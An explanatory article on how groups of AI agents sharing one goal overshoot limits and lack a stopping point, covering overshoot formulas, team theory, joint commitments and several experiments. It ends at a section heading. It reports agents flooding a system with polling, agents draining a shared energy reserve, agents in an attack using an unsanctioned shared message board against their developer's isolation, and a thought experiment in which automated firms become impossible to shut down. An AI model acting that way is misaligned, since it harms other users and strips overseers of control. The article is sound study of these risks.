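# How groups of AI agents with one shared goal fail to stop

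## What it means for a group to have no point at which it stops

A group of AI agents has no stopping point when its members work towards one goal and nothing in the group's procedure can stop the whole group. Such a group may go past a limit that its designers, and sometimes its own members, would have respected. The subject belongs to multi-agent safety, the branch of AI safety that deals with harms from several AI systems acting together.

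An *agent* is a system that observes, chooses actions and carries them out towards a goal. Suppose a company puts twenty agents to work on one server and tells them all to maximise completed jobs. Each job requires sending requests to the server, which can safely take 1,000 an hour. Each agent sends the 60 an hour that its instructions allow, so together they send 1,200. The company has asked nobody to watch the total.

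Completed jobs are the group's *shared objective*, the one goal by which every member judges its actions. The 1,000 requests are the *acceptable limit*: a bound on the group's total effect, or on what it may touch, that the people responsible want it to respect. *Overshoot* is the amount by which the group's combined action passes that limit. If agent $i$ sends $x_i$ requests an hour and the limit is $L$, then

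$$\text{overshoot} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{20} x_i - L\Big) = 20 \times 60 - 1000 = 200.$$

The same instructions would have kept the server safe with sixteen agents, which would have sent 960 requests in total. The seventeenth agent raises the total to 1,020, even though no agent behaves differently.

If an engineer checks the load after ten minutes and switches off a few agents, the group has only overshot. If nobody checks, and the overshoot continues or grows because nothing in the group's procedure ends it, the case is a *collective runaway*. The engineer made a *stopping decision*, which is a choice by an identifiable person, agent or rule that ends the whole group's activity (or, in this milder form, brings it back under the limit). A group with no stopping point can still halt within the hour if it crashes or its job queue empties, but neither event is a stopping decision, because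 nobody chose it.

### What the agents are and how people run them

Most of the agents in this literature are language models with tools. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a loop in which a program, the runtime, gives the model context and the model acts by calling tools. The loop repeats until something determines that the task is done. In some software frameworks, this is a rule in the runtime, which a developer has to write for each task. In many others, the decision depends partly on the model's own signals.

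Those signals can be wrong in both directions. In one telecom support task, the customer's connection had to reach 200 Mbps, but the model declared the task done after measuring 27.5 Mbps, and the runtime stopped. Wang and colleagues also asked models to label the stage of the task in every message to the customer. GPT-6 Astra labelled the stage correctly every time in the middle of a task, but only 48.1% of the time once the task was complete, and its wrong labels all named an earlier stage. These figures ignore a formatting error that made every one of its labels fail the strict test. The labels did not control the loop, so the experiment shows what a framework could learn from the model, but not how long the agent would have kept running.

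Operators commonly run many such agents in one of three ways. An operator can start copies in parallel, each with its own context and no view of the others, as on the server. Copies of one model with similar prompts tend to make similar choices, including similar mistakes, which is called *correlated behaviour*. The operator can instead use a *coordinator*, an agent that assigns parts of the task to subagents, may have authority to halt them, and collects the results. Or the agents can work as peers who share a forum, such as a message board or a common file, and divide the work among themselves.

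How a run ends is a separate design choice from how the agents are arranged. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists what it takes to specify a group of language-model agents, including who may message whom, how authority is distributed, how the outputs combine, and what terminates the run. Common stopping conditions are a maximum number of rounds, agreement among the agents within some tolerance, and an outside trigger such as an exhausted budget.

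Researchers who train groups of agents have a formal version of the shared objective, the *common payoff*. *LangMARL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for groups of language-model agents, sets it out in the standard way. At step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$, each of $N$ agents takes an action $a_t^i$, and all of them receive the same reward:

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t^1, \ldots, a_t^N).$$

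Each agent has its own policy $\pi_i$, a rule that picks its action from its own observation $o_i$ alone. The team's aim is the joint policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. On the server, $R$ counts jobs completed, whoever completed them. The request total appears nowhere in $R$. It does not appear in any $o_i$ either, unless someone puts it there. (A language-model agent in ordinary use gets its goal as a sentence in a prompt, so the common payoff is a model of its situation, and sometimes a rough one.)

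### Three questions to ask of any group

A group has one objective, in the sense used here, if its members have identical preferences over outcomes, as when they all want only that their team wins. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes identical goals from symmetric ones, as when two agents each want a prize only one can win. People rarely have identical goals, since even team-mates care who scores, but a developer can give many AI agents exactly the same goal.

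*Is there a limit outside that objective?* Suppose 1,200 requests an hour slow the server so badly that fewer jobs get done. Then $R$ falls, and the agents have made a mistake by their own measure, which better planning or learning might correct. Suppose instead that the server keeps up with the agents' requests, but other customers' pages stop loading. Then $R$ does not fall. The limit lies outside the objective only in this second case, and getting better at the objective will not bring the group back under the limit.

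Each of the twenty agents can end its own activity. If one quits, the total falls to 1,140, but four have to quit before the server is safe, and no agent knows whether it should be one of the four. A decision to stop the group requires someone, or some rule, with access to the total and the power to act on all the agents. If the agents also have a joint commitment, which no single member can cancel for all, that has to be undone too.

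Research on how groups of language-model agents terminate has mostly dealt with how they can know when a task is finished. *DIG to Heal* (2026) defines "missing termination" as the case in which the agents have no available work left and nobody submits the result within a reasonable time. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) deals with agents that refine a common answer. Existing systems often stop after a fixed number of rounds, and without a suitable protocol the group cannot tell a momentary agreement from a stable one. Both papers assume a job with an end. The goal "maximise completed jobs" has no end as long as jobs keep arriving, so even a group that recognised every finished task would have no point at which to stop.

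### Neighbouring problems

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and *conflict* is the same failure among agents with different goals. *Collusion* is cooperation that people did not want. The server case resembles each of these but fits none exactly.

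Miscoordination looks like the closest match because the agents share a goal. In one of the report's experiments, two models shared the goal of clearing a path for an emergency vehicle. One was trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. But the report measures miscoordination by how far agents fall short of the best outcome for their common objective. At 1,200 requests an hour, the server agents may be achieving that outcome, in which case they are coordinating very well by this measure.

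This report uses "conflict" to mean any outcome among agents with partly different goals that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that someone could do better without anyone doing worse. That includes the *tragedy of the commons*, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more and the resource collapses. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on fishing a lake, grazing a pasture and limiting pollution, and even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. Each agent in those tests had a private interest in its own share. The server agents have none, so there is no selfish gain for a fine or a bargain to offset. Counting the server's other customers as players would not make the case a conflict under this definition, because the group would complete fewer jobs if it sent fewer requests, so the overloaded server may well be on the Pareto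 frontier.

An ambiguous prompt is the borderline case for the commons. "Maximise completed jobs" can mean the group's jobs or the agent's own. If an agent accepts an offer to hand a job to a faster agent, it is behaving as a member with a common payoff would, but if it keeps the job, the twenty agents are like herders sharing a pasture. Hammond and colleagues give a borderline case for conflict more generally, in which two self-driving cars share a road. Each could gain a little from a risky overtaking manoeuvre, but a collision would be so much worse for both that the report treats their goals as approximately identical.

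Collusion is the closest term. It usually suggests secret dealing at a third party's expense, but the report extends it to agents with compatible interests that are "jointly misaligned", meaning that their common aim is at odds with what people want. This describes the server agents' aim fairly well, but not what they do, because the company wanted them to work towards one goal, they hide nothing, and as parallel copies they never exchange a message. Their separate requests add up to 1,200. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a borderline case. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents in that attack shared an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

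The remaining case is the *single agent caught in a loop*, which engineers know best. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes one version, a "termination miss", in which the agent keeps reasoning or calling tools after it has given its final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving a loop several independent exits. The loop should end when a verifier confirms the goal, when it reaches a hard cap of typically 20 to 50 steps, when a budget runs out, when the last few steps have changed nothing, or when it hits an error that repetition can't fix. These precautions are sensible, but a company could install all of them in all twenty agents and still not protect the server, because each exit checks only one agent's record, and each record shows nothing wrong. If an agent does reach its cap, the operator who wants more jobs done starts another.

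*$\lambda_A$* (2026), which develops a formal language for checking how developers put agents together, flags any multi-agent chat that has no limit on turns or rounds and no message that counts as an ending. Such a chat is an unbounded loop with several agents in it. It is also a collective runaway if the talk passes some limit, such as a spending cap. In either case, one line of configuration ends it. The paper's analysis of 663 real configurations found six alternative ways of ending a run, from iteration limits to a phrase that the software looks for in the model's output.

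### When a group acts as if it were one agent

Hammond and colleagues reserve the term *emergent agency* for goals or abilities that belong to a collective and to none of its parts, as when a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could. They distinguish these from "mere accumulations". The load that the twenty agents put on the server is an accumulation, twenty times 60, so it does not show that the group "wants" to overload the server, in the way people say a swarm or a company wants something.

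Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn the distinction into a test. A group counts as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. The test needs two models of the same group, a detailed one $M$ with every member in it and a coarse one $M^*$ in which the group is a single decision-maker. A mapping $\tau$ translates detailed outcomes $V$ into coarse outcomes $V^*$, and a mapping $\omega$ translates changes to the detailed model into changes to the coarse one. The coarse model is valid if, for every change $y$ that the translation covers,

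$$P_{M;\,y}\big(\tau(V)\big) = P_{M^*;\,\omega(y)}\big(V^*\big).$$

If you change something about the members, let them react and summarise the result, you get what the coarse model predicts from the translated change. The group is then an agent if the single decision-maker in $M^*$ picks the best response to some objective in every situation. The definition also requires its behaviour to differ between at least two situations, because any behaviour trivially maximises an objective that never varies.

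Their simplest example is a learning system with two parts. An actor picks the actions that a critic scores highly, and the critic's only objective is to predict rewards accurately. They prove that the pair, seen as one agent, maximises reward, even though neither part does so on its own.

They also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They then tested whether a model that treated each country as a single agent could predict the effect of changing the citizens' preferences. Under a voting rule that charges each voter for the effect of their vote on the others (the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism), the model's prediction error was 95.0% lower than that of a baseline that ignored the change. When the median vote decided, the error was 88.6% lower. When one random citizen decided for everybody, the model did 9.3% worse than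 the baseline. So whether a group behaves like an agent can depend on how its members' choices are combined. The group needs neither a leader nor a common objective, so a market of buyers and sellers might also behave like an agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be an agent in the non-trivial sense if every member's policy stays the same whatever the others do and whatever the payoffs are, and if the coarse model keeps all the information the group's decision depends on. Twenty agents that send 60 requests an hour regardless would fall under this result, and they would still overload the server. Collective runaway therefore does not require a collective agent. The paper offers proofs and a simulation of voters, and treats language-model agents only as a possible application, so it is an open question how often real groups of them would count as agents in this sense.

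The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of group react differently to a partial stop. If someone switches off five of the twenty and the other fifteen carry on as before, the load drops to 900 and the server is safe. If the fifteen instead notice the missing jobs and start five new copies, the load returns to 1,200, and anyone who wants it lower has to stop the whole group.

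## Why a group maximising one objective passes its limit

The twenty agents on the server pass 1,000 requests an hour because nobody wrote that limit into their goal. A group can also pass a limit that all its members care about, either because no member can see the group's total or because they learn it too late. These causes need different fixes, since a penalty for overloading the server doesn't help an agent that can't tell whether the server is overloaded. A live display of the load would provide that information, but only to agents that have a reason to look at it.

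### The limit is missing from the objective

Suppose the agents may choose their own rates, and that the number of jobs they complete in an hour depends on their total requests $X$ like this:

$$J(X) = X - \frac{X^2}{4000}.$$

Each extra request helps less than the one before, and the number of jobs completed, $J$, peaks at $X = 2000$ requests. The group completes 750 jobs at the limit of 1,000 requests and 1,000 jobs at 2,000. If the common payoff is only $J$, a capable group will make 2,000 requests and do more harm than a less capable group that never finds the peak.

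The company could charge the group $c$ jobs for every request above the limit $L$:

$$R(X) = J(X) - c\,\max(0,\ X - L).$$

At the limit, one more request is worth half a job, so the group stops there only if $c$ is at least 0.5. If the company sets $c$ at 0.3, the group carries on until the next request is worth 0.3 of a job, which happens at 1,400. An objective can therefore mention a limit and still leave it out in effect, because the designers have priced it too low. (How an agent should balance several goals is a larger problem than choosing one price.)

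Most operators write their goals in words, which makes the limit even less clear. "Complete as many jobs as you can, but keep the load reasonable" sets only a vague limit, because each agent has to guess what "reasonable" means. If one of twenty copies takes it to allow a heavy load, the rest probably will too.

### No agent can see the total

Now suppose the objective weights overload correctly, and every agent would rather lose a job than overload the server. Economists study this situation in *team theory*, which Jacob Marschak introduced in the 1950s and developed with Roy Radner in a 1972 book. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information.

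Let $s$ be the state of the world, including things that no single agent knows. Agent $i$ observes only $\eta_i(s)$ and follows a rule $\delta_i$ that turns this observation into an action. The designer's problem is to choose all the rules together so as to maximise one expected payoff:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\ldots,\delta_N}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[u\big(\delta_1(\eta_1(s)),\ \ldots,\ \delta_N(\eta_N(s)),\ s\big)\Big].$$

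All members share one $u$, so nothing that helps one can hurt another, and the designer needs no fines or bonuses. Pratt and Zeckhauser, who write on incentives in organisations, say that team members have an "automatic incentive to co-operate", subject to the limits and costs of passing information. The formula includes those limits because the rule $\delta_i$ can respond only to $\eta_i(s)$, which is what agent $i$ observes. If that doesn't include the group's total, no rule can make the agent respond to the total.

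This does no harm if nothing changes. Twenty agents that know there are twenty of them can each send 50 requests an hour without communicating. But suppose the operator runs ten copies on half the days and twenty on the rest, and has to write one rule for all of them in advance. For simplicity, assume that each request completes one job and that each request above 1,000 makes the team lose $c$ jobs.

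If the agents knew how many they were, they would send 100 requests an hour each on quiet days and 50 each on busy ones, and the team would complete 1,000 jobs an hour every day. The agents agree about everything, but they don't know their number, so the operator has to pick one rate for all days. At 50 each, the team completes 500 jobs on quiet days and 1,000 on busy ones, an average of 750. At 100 each, it completes 1,000 on quiet days and scores $2000 - 1000c$ on busy ones, an average of $1500 - 500c$. The average changes linearly between these two rates, so no rate in between beats both. The higher rate wins whenever $c$ is below 1.5. At $c = 1.25$, the best rate for the team is therefore 100, which overloads the server by 1,000 requests an hour on half of all days, even though the objective includes the limit and every request above it subtracts more from the team's score than it adds.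 At $c = 2$, the best rate is 50, which never overloads the server but leaves it half idle on half of all days.

Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, developed a more detailed version. Several enterprise managers each run a production process that needs some of a scarce resource, which a resource manager allocates. All of them want to maximise expected total output. Each enterprise manager knows the state of his own process, and the resource manager knows the supply. Groves and Radner deliberately left out incentives. They asked the reader to picture the managers as computers that an engineer has to program, with communication channels of limited capacity, so their model fits a group of software agents fairly well.

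They compared four arrangements, from no communication to complete communication. With no messages, the resource manager's best option is to divide the supply equally. A single exchange, in which the resource manager announces a price and the enterprises reply with their demands, gives the same expected output as full reports from the enterprises to the resource manager. It also comes close to complete communication when there are many enterprises. These results depend on quadratic production functions and independent chance variations.

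Lack of information reduces this team's output but never causes overshoot, because the resource manager knows the supply in all four arrangements and always hands out exactly that much. The server has no resource manager, and each agent decides for itself how much to take, so the same lack of information can cause overload.

A designer can't always calculate the best rules either. Radner showed that simple linear rules are optimal when the payoff is quadratic and all the uncertain quantities follow a normal distribution. But *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general problem NP-hard, even though all the members want the same thing. This means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

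#### Giving every agent the whole limit

A group can exceed a shared limit if the operator gives the limit to each agent without saying that it applies to the whole group. Suppose a service can take 100 requests a minute, and the operator puts "stay under 100 requests a minute" in the prompt of each of 20 agents. If each agent reads this as its own allowance, the group may send nearly 2,000 requests a minute, about 1,900 too many, even though each agent's log shows that it obeyed. In general, $N$ agents that each use the whole of a limit $L$ exceed it by $(N-1)L$.

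If each agent is limited to a twentieth of the total, or 5 requests a minute, 20 agents send at most 100. This works as long as the operator has counted the agents correctly. If only eight agents have anything to do, the group can use only 40 of its 100 requests. If someone later starts ten more copies with the same prompt, the group can send 150, and again each agent's log shows it within its limit. An agent could also read the original sentence as a limit on the whole group, which is what the operator meant, but it would then need to know the group's total, which it can't see.

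#### Agents that make the same choice

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they soon wrote background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs.

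A small group of agents can produce such a number. One program that makes 30 requests a second makes 108,000 an hour, so twenty of them would pass 2.4 million in under an hour and a quarter. Frequent polling can be a sensible choice for an agent that has the system to itself, but it floods the system when every agent does it at once. Anthropic attributes this to correlated behaviour, which it expects even where agents have many options. In another of the company's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their code branch the same name.

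The agents in the job-queue experiment probably did not share a goal. They polled to get "their jobs" through, which suggests that each had its own jobs to place, like the herders who share a pasture. The flood of requests was still bad for nearly all of them, whether the jobs are counted separately or together. A common payoff would have given each agent a reason to hold back, but no agent could have learned from it how much the others were sending. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, and adds that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and the model's tendency to collaborate.

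Another of the company's experiments comes closer to a team in Radner's sense. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Nothing in the task set the agents against each other, and they could talk before they voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that should have decided the choice in favour of the better one were each known to only one agent. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models in only 17 to 36%. The experiment tested choosing an option, not respecting a limit, so it bears on the server only by analogy. But it suggests that if one agent in twenty notices the server slowing down, the other nineteen may hear about it and carry on.

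### The news arrives too late

An agent that can see the total usually sees it as it was some time ago. This matters most when the limit is on an amount that accumulates. Suppose a company allows its agents to send 10,000 emails in a campaign. There are $N$ agents, each sends $r$ emails a minute, and news that the group has reached the limit takes $d$ minutes to arrive. All of them keep sending in the meantime, so

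$$\text{overshoot} = N \times r \times d.$$

If 50 agents each send 2 emails a minute and the delay is 3 minutes, the group overshoots by 300 emails. One agent with the same speed and delay overshoots by 6.

The number of agents affects the overshoot only by raising the total rate. A single agent that sent 100 emails a minute would also overshoot by 300, but anyone who looked at it would see that it was fast, while each of the 50 agents looks slow. The number of agents can also change more easily than the speed of each one. If the agents can start copies of themselves, and the group doubles during the three minutes, the overshoot rises from 300 to about 433.

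The news also rarely reaches every agent at once. An agent in the middle of a long task may not read its messages until it has finished. If agent $i$ gets the news after $d_i$ minutes, the overshoot is $r\sum_i d_i$. For example, if 49 agents stop after one minute and the last stops after an hour, the group overshoots by 218 emails, 120 of them sent by the late agent.

The company could stay within the limit by sending the stop signal early, but it would have to know $N$, $r$ and $d$ beforehand. With these figures, it would send the signal at 9,700 emails, and the group would stop at 10,000. If the company assumes a delay of three minutes and the delay turns out to be five, the group still overshoots by 200 emails.

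A rate limit, like the one on the server, produces a different pattern. Suppose each of the twenty agents checks the group's total for the last hour, then sends 40 requests in the next hour if that total was above 1,000 and 60 if it wasn't. The group alternates between 1,200 and 800 requests an hour for as long as it runs. It breaks the limit every other hour, even though every agent aims to respect the limit and sees the correct total. If only ten agents cut back, the total would be exactly 1,000, but identical agents with identical readings have no way to settle which ten unless they choose at random or someone tells them.

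### Four agents that drained a reserve they could see

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents could clearly see what they were using up. Four copies of one language model played households that both produce and use electricity. Each household had 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needed 10 kWh at night, which left it 2.75 kWh short, or 11 kWh for the four. Each could switch off up to 3 kWh of its night-time use or draw on a shared reserve, which held up to 60 kWh and started at 30.

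A renewable source topped up the reserve every day. If the reserve held $S$ and had capacity $K$, the source added

$$r\,S\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right),$$

where $r$ sets how fast the reserve renews itself. The inflow is greatest when the reserve is half full, where it equals $rK/4$. It falls to nothing when the reserve is empty, so a group that drains the reserve gets no more from the source unless the members put some of their own electricity back.

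The researchers kept the households' needs the same and changed only $r$. In the abundance condition, the greatest possible inflow was 13.75 kWh a day, more than the 11 the group needed. It was exactly 11 in the threshold condition, and 10 and 9.17 in the two scarcity conditions. The researchers ran each of three models ten times in each condition, with 24 rounds per run. Their main measure, the reserve gap, is how far the reserve fell below half of its current capacity on average, as a fraction of that half. A gap of 0 means that the reserve never ended a night below half, and a gap of 1 would mean that it was empty throughout.

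| Model | Abundance (13.75 kWh) | Threshold (11 kWh) | Scarcity (10 kWh) | Higher scarcity (9.17 kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

The models left the reserve alone in the two conditions without scarcity, so the prompt does not simply make them drain any reserve. Slow renewal does not explain the result either, because the gaps were even larger, between 0.63 and 0.72, when the researchers restored fast renewal and raised the households' needs to match.

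Under the higher scarcity, the four households together fell short by 1.83 kWh a night. Ignoring wear on the reserve, each could have covered its share by cutting less than 0.5 kWh of the 3 kWh it could do without. Instead, in 29 of the 30 runs the group drained the reserve to 0.5 kWh or less. The Grok groups first did so in round 14 on average, and the GPT groups in round 20. After that, the same agents that had drained the reserve had to buy expensive electricity from the grid, and more than 93% of all grid purchases fell in the second half of the run.

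With greater reasoning effort, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT's and Grok's gaps did not improve.

The prompt told each agent to maintain its "own operational continuity", so the group had no shared objective. It never asked the agents to preserve the reserve, cooperate or serve the group, but it did warn them that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone. The agents could not send messages. Each round, they saw the reserve's level, its capacity and the expected inflow, but not what the others had requested. They could therefore see the group's combined effect on the reserve, one round late, throughout a decline that lasted a dozen rounds or more. This means that a hidden total or delayed feedback explains little of the decline.

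Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what ideal decision-makers would do. In one calculation, a planner chooses a single policy for all four households to maximise their total service. In the other, each household maximises only its own. Both depend on a discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much later rounds count. At $\gamma = 0.95$ even the selfish households keep the reserve healthy, so selfishness alone does not drain it. At $\gamma = 0.90$ they drain it about as badly as Grok did, with a gap of 0.582 under the higher scarcity, while the planner keeps the gap at zero.

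The calculation suggests that, even with agents this short-sighted, a single goal for the whole group would have saved the reserve. But it also assumes that one planner makes the decision, which makes it easier for the shared goal to succeed. Four separate agents that all wanted the best for the group would still have to choose compatible amounts without talking. The researchers did not test that case, which would tell us the most about groups with a common payoff. They also point out that poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve renews and a failure to coordinate could each have caused the same decline, and that their experiment can't tell these apart.

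### The production web

Some researchers worry that the same pattern could occur across an entire economy. The best-known version of this worry is the production web, a thought experiment in Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

1. Developers publish software that can do almost all of a manager's job, and competing firms sell versions of it.
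2. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so nearly all of them do.
3. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until together they can run without anyone else.
4. Each company in effect maximises production in its own industry. Its true objective is a large and opaque set of parameters, which developers tuned for productive business practices in the early days of the boom.
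5. People lose track. The companies move to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators no paper trail, and since goods are so cheap it is hard to prove harm in court.
6. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down their well-defended facilities.
7. The companies use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

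All the causes of overshoot are present at once in this story: nobody counts the farmland, nobody outside the companies can see what they are doing as a whole, and the public reacts too late. The companies have similar objectives, each for its own industry, rather than one shared objective, and competition keeps them all moving in the same direction.

Critch told several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate and keep up. He calls what happens a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. In the production web, a company that slows down loses business to those that don't, much as fifteen server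 agents might replace five that someone had switched off. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down particular systems would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the story describes AI systems that are individually misaligned, which is the ordinary alignment problem. He asked why a company would maximise production if its AI served its shareholders. In his view, a company with an aligned AI would also automate, trade and produce at full speed, but would then spend the proceeds on what its owners wanted. If oxygen ran short, its AI would work on securing oxygen. An aligned chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading.

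He also doubted that competition could force the outcome, because caring about people costs so little. By his rough estimate, if everyone else reinvested 99% of their income and one owner reinvested 95%, that owner's share of the world would fall by about half in the time it took the economy to grow 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is nearer a third, which helps his case.)

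Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined a board whose AI chief executive checks in with it regularly. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to skip them. The AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board does this, though each wishes the others would stop. On his account, each AI did what its board told it to do, and the bargaining between the boards failed.

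Christiano did not accept this. He considered an AI clearly misaligned if it kept its owners content from one decision to the next while drifting away from what they really wanted. Another commenter suggested that he and Critch differed over how much work the check-ins would take. If a few people could do one in a couple of days, the AI would be only slightly off course, and rivalry would explain why the boards skip it. If each took a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the AI would have been badly aligned to begin with. Critch also thought that firms bent on production would cooperate with each other better than their human owners could, but Christiano saw no reason for rival firms to give away what they knew. The thread ended without agreement, and since the story is a thought experiment, it contains no data that could have settled the matter.

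Christiano's diagnosis looks like the better fit when copies of one model work for one company and their goal leaves out the limit. The twenty server agents have no rivals to keep up with. Their goal left out the other customers, and a better goal would change what they do. But Critch has a point about degrees, because an engineer who tested only one agent with that goal would approve it.

Neither account fits the fifty agents that send emails. Even if they all have the goal of stopping the campaign at 10,000 emails and face no competitor, they will still send 10,300 if there is a three-minute delay.

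## What agents commit to together, and when they may give it up

Each of the fifty agents that sent emails could stop without asking the others. Members of a team are often less free to stop. If they have a joint commitment, a member that leaves may let the others down, and the others may remain committed. Philosophers have worked out what such a commitment consists of for people, and since about 1990 computer scientists have done the same for software agents.

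### Two accounts of acting together

*Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2007) gives singing a duet, painting a house and pushing a car as standard examples of joint action. Suppose Ann and Ben have agreed to paint a house together. Halfway through, Ann learns that the old paint contains lead and that its dust is blowing into a school playground. May she leave, and does the painting stop if she does?

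On Margaret Gilbert's theory, set out in *On Social Facts* (1989), Ann and Ben have a joint commitment, which they created together and can only rescind together, unless they agreed otherwise at the start. Her best-known example is two people out for a walk. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain, which would be odd if each had only a private plan to walk. On this account, Ann can break the commitment but cannot cancel it alone. Gilbert accepts that a moral reason can outweigh what the parties owe each other, so Ann may stop painting for the children's sake. Ben could then treat the broken commitment as over, but it does not require him to stop painting.

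Michael Bratman defines shared intention in terms of ordinary individual intentions. In his 1993 paper *Shared Intention*, Ann and Ben share an intention to paint the house if each intends that they paint it, each intends them to do so through both their intentions and through plans that fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. Their plans would not fit together if Ann insisted on red all over and Ben on blue. The definition does not include obligation. Two singers could share the intention to sing a duet even if each announced that they felt free to walk off at any moment. Ann will usually have led Ben to rely on her, and ordinary morality then requires her to warn him if she is going to quit. When she changes her mind, the shared intention ends because her own intention was part of it, and Ben can carry on alone or find someone else.

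Gilbert's and Bratman's accounts both let Ann leave for a good enough reason, but her leaving doesn't make Ben stop on either one. Likewise, if one of the twenty agents on the server quits because it sees the harm, the other nineteen are still jointly committed on Gilbert's account. On Bratman's, the intention that all twenty shared is gone, but the nineteen can form a new one at once, and they have good reason to because they share a payoff. The accounts differ more over what the agent that quits owes the others. If developers trained agents to honour commitments as Gilbert describes them, an agent that was right to leave might come back because the others complained.

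### The joint persistent goal

Computer scientists needed a definition they could build into a program. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with two drivers in a convoy. A leads the way until B knows how to get home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. But the arrangement is fragile. If A realises that he doesn't know the way, nothing in the arrangement keeps him from speeding off. Even if neither driver would do this, each may suspect that the other would. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

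Later researchers usually cite the version in *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991). Let $p$ be the result the team wants, such as "100 reports are finished", and let $q$ be its reason for wanting that result, such as "the client needs them". The team has a *joint persistent goal* to achieve $p$, relative to $q$, if three conditions hold.

1. The members mutually believe that $p$ is not yet true. Mutual belief means that everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end.
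2. They mutually believe that they all want $p$ to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that $p$ is true, that $p$ can never be true, or that $q$ is false, they go on mutually believing that each of them has $p$ as a *weak achievement goal*.

The last condition contains the three exits: the team may give up its goal when the members mutually believe it achieved, impossible or irrelevant. In the notation of the 1990 paper, for two agents, the whole definition is

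$$\mathrm{JPG}(p,q) = \mathrm{MB}(\neg p)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{MG}(p)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{UNTIL}\big[\,\mathrm{MB}(p)\vee\mathrm{MB}(\Box\neg p)\vee\mathrm{MB}(\neg q),\ \ \mathrm{WMG}(p)\,\big].$$

Here $\mathrm{MB}$ is mutual belief, $\mathrm{MG}$ is mutual belief that both agents want $p$, $\Box\neg p$ means that $p$ will never be true, and $\mathrm{WMG}$ is mutual belief that both have $p$ as a weak goal.

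The definition uses a weak goal because agents learn things at different times. Suppose it instead required every member to want $p$ until all of them mutually believed $p$ was impossible. A member that privately discovered this would, if rational, stop wanting $p$ before the mutual belief existed, and so break the definition. A member with a weak goal either still wants $p$, or has privately concluded that $p$ is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and wants the whole team to know. Stone (2005) sets out these four cases for students in *Autonomous Multiagent Systems*. A member that learns the work is pointless must therefore tell the rest, and they can rely on being told.

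Levesque and colleagues also prove that every member of such a team is individually committed to $p$, and that a member can't drop $p$ merely because it suspects another member has dropped it. It has to keep going even if it thinks another member is on the way to tell it to stop. They defend this rule because a member who works too long knows that its partners will eventually tell it so, and because no project would survive if everyone quit at the first doubt. The rule is sensible for a convoy, but in a group that is doing harm, the agents carry on by default, and an agent with doubts has to convince the whole team before it may stop.

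#### Helicopters that waited for a dead scout

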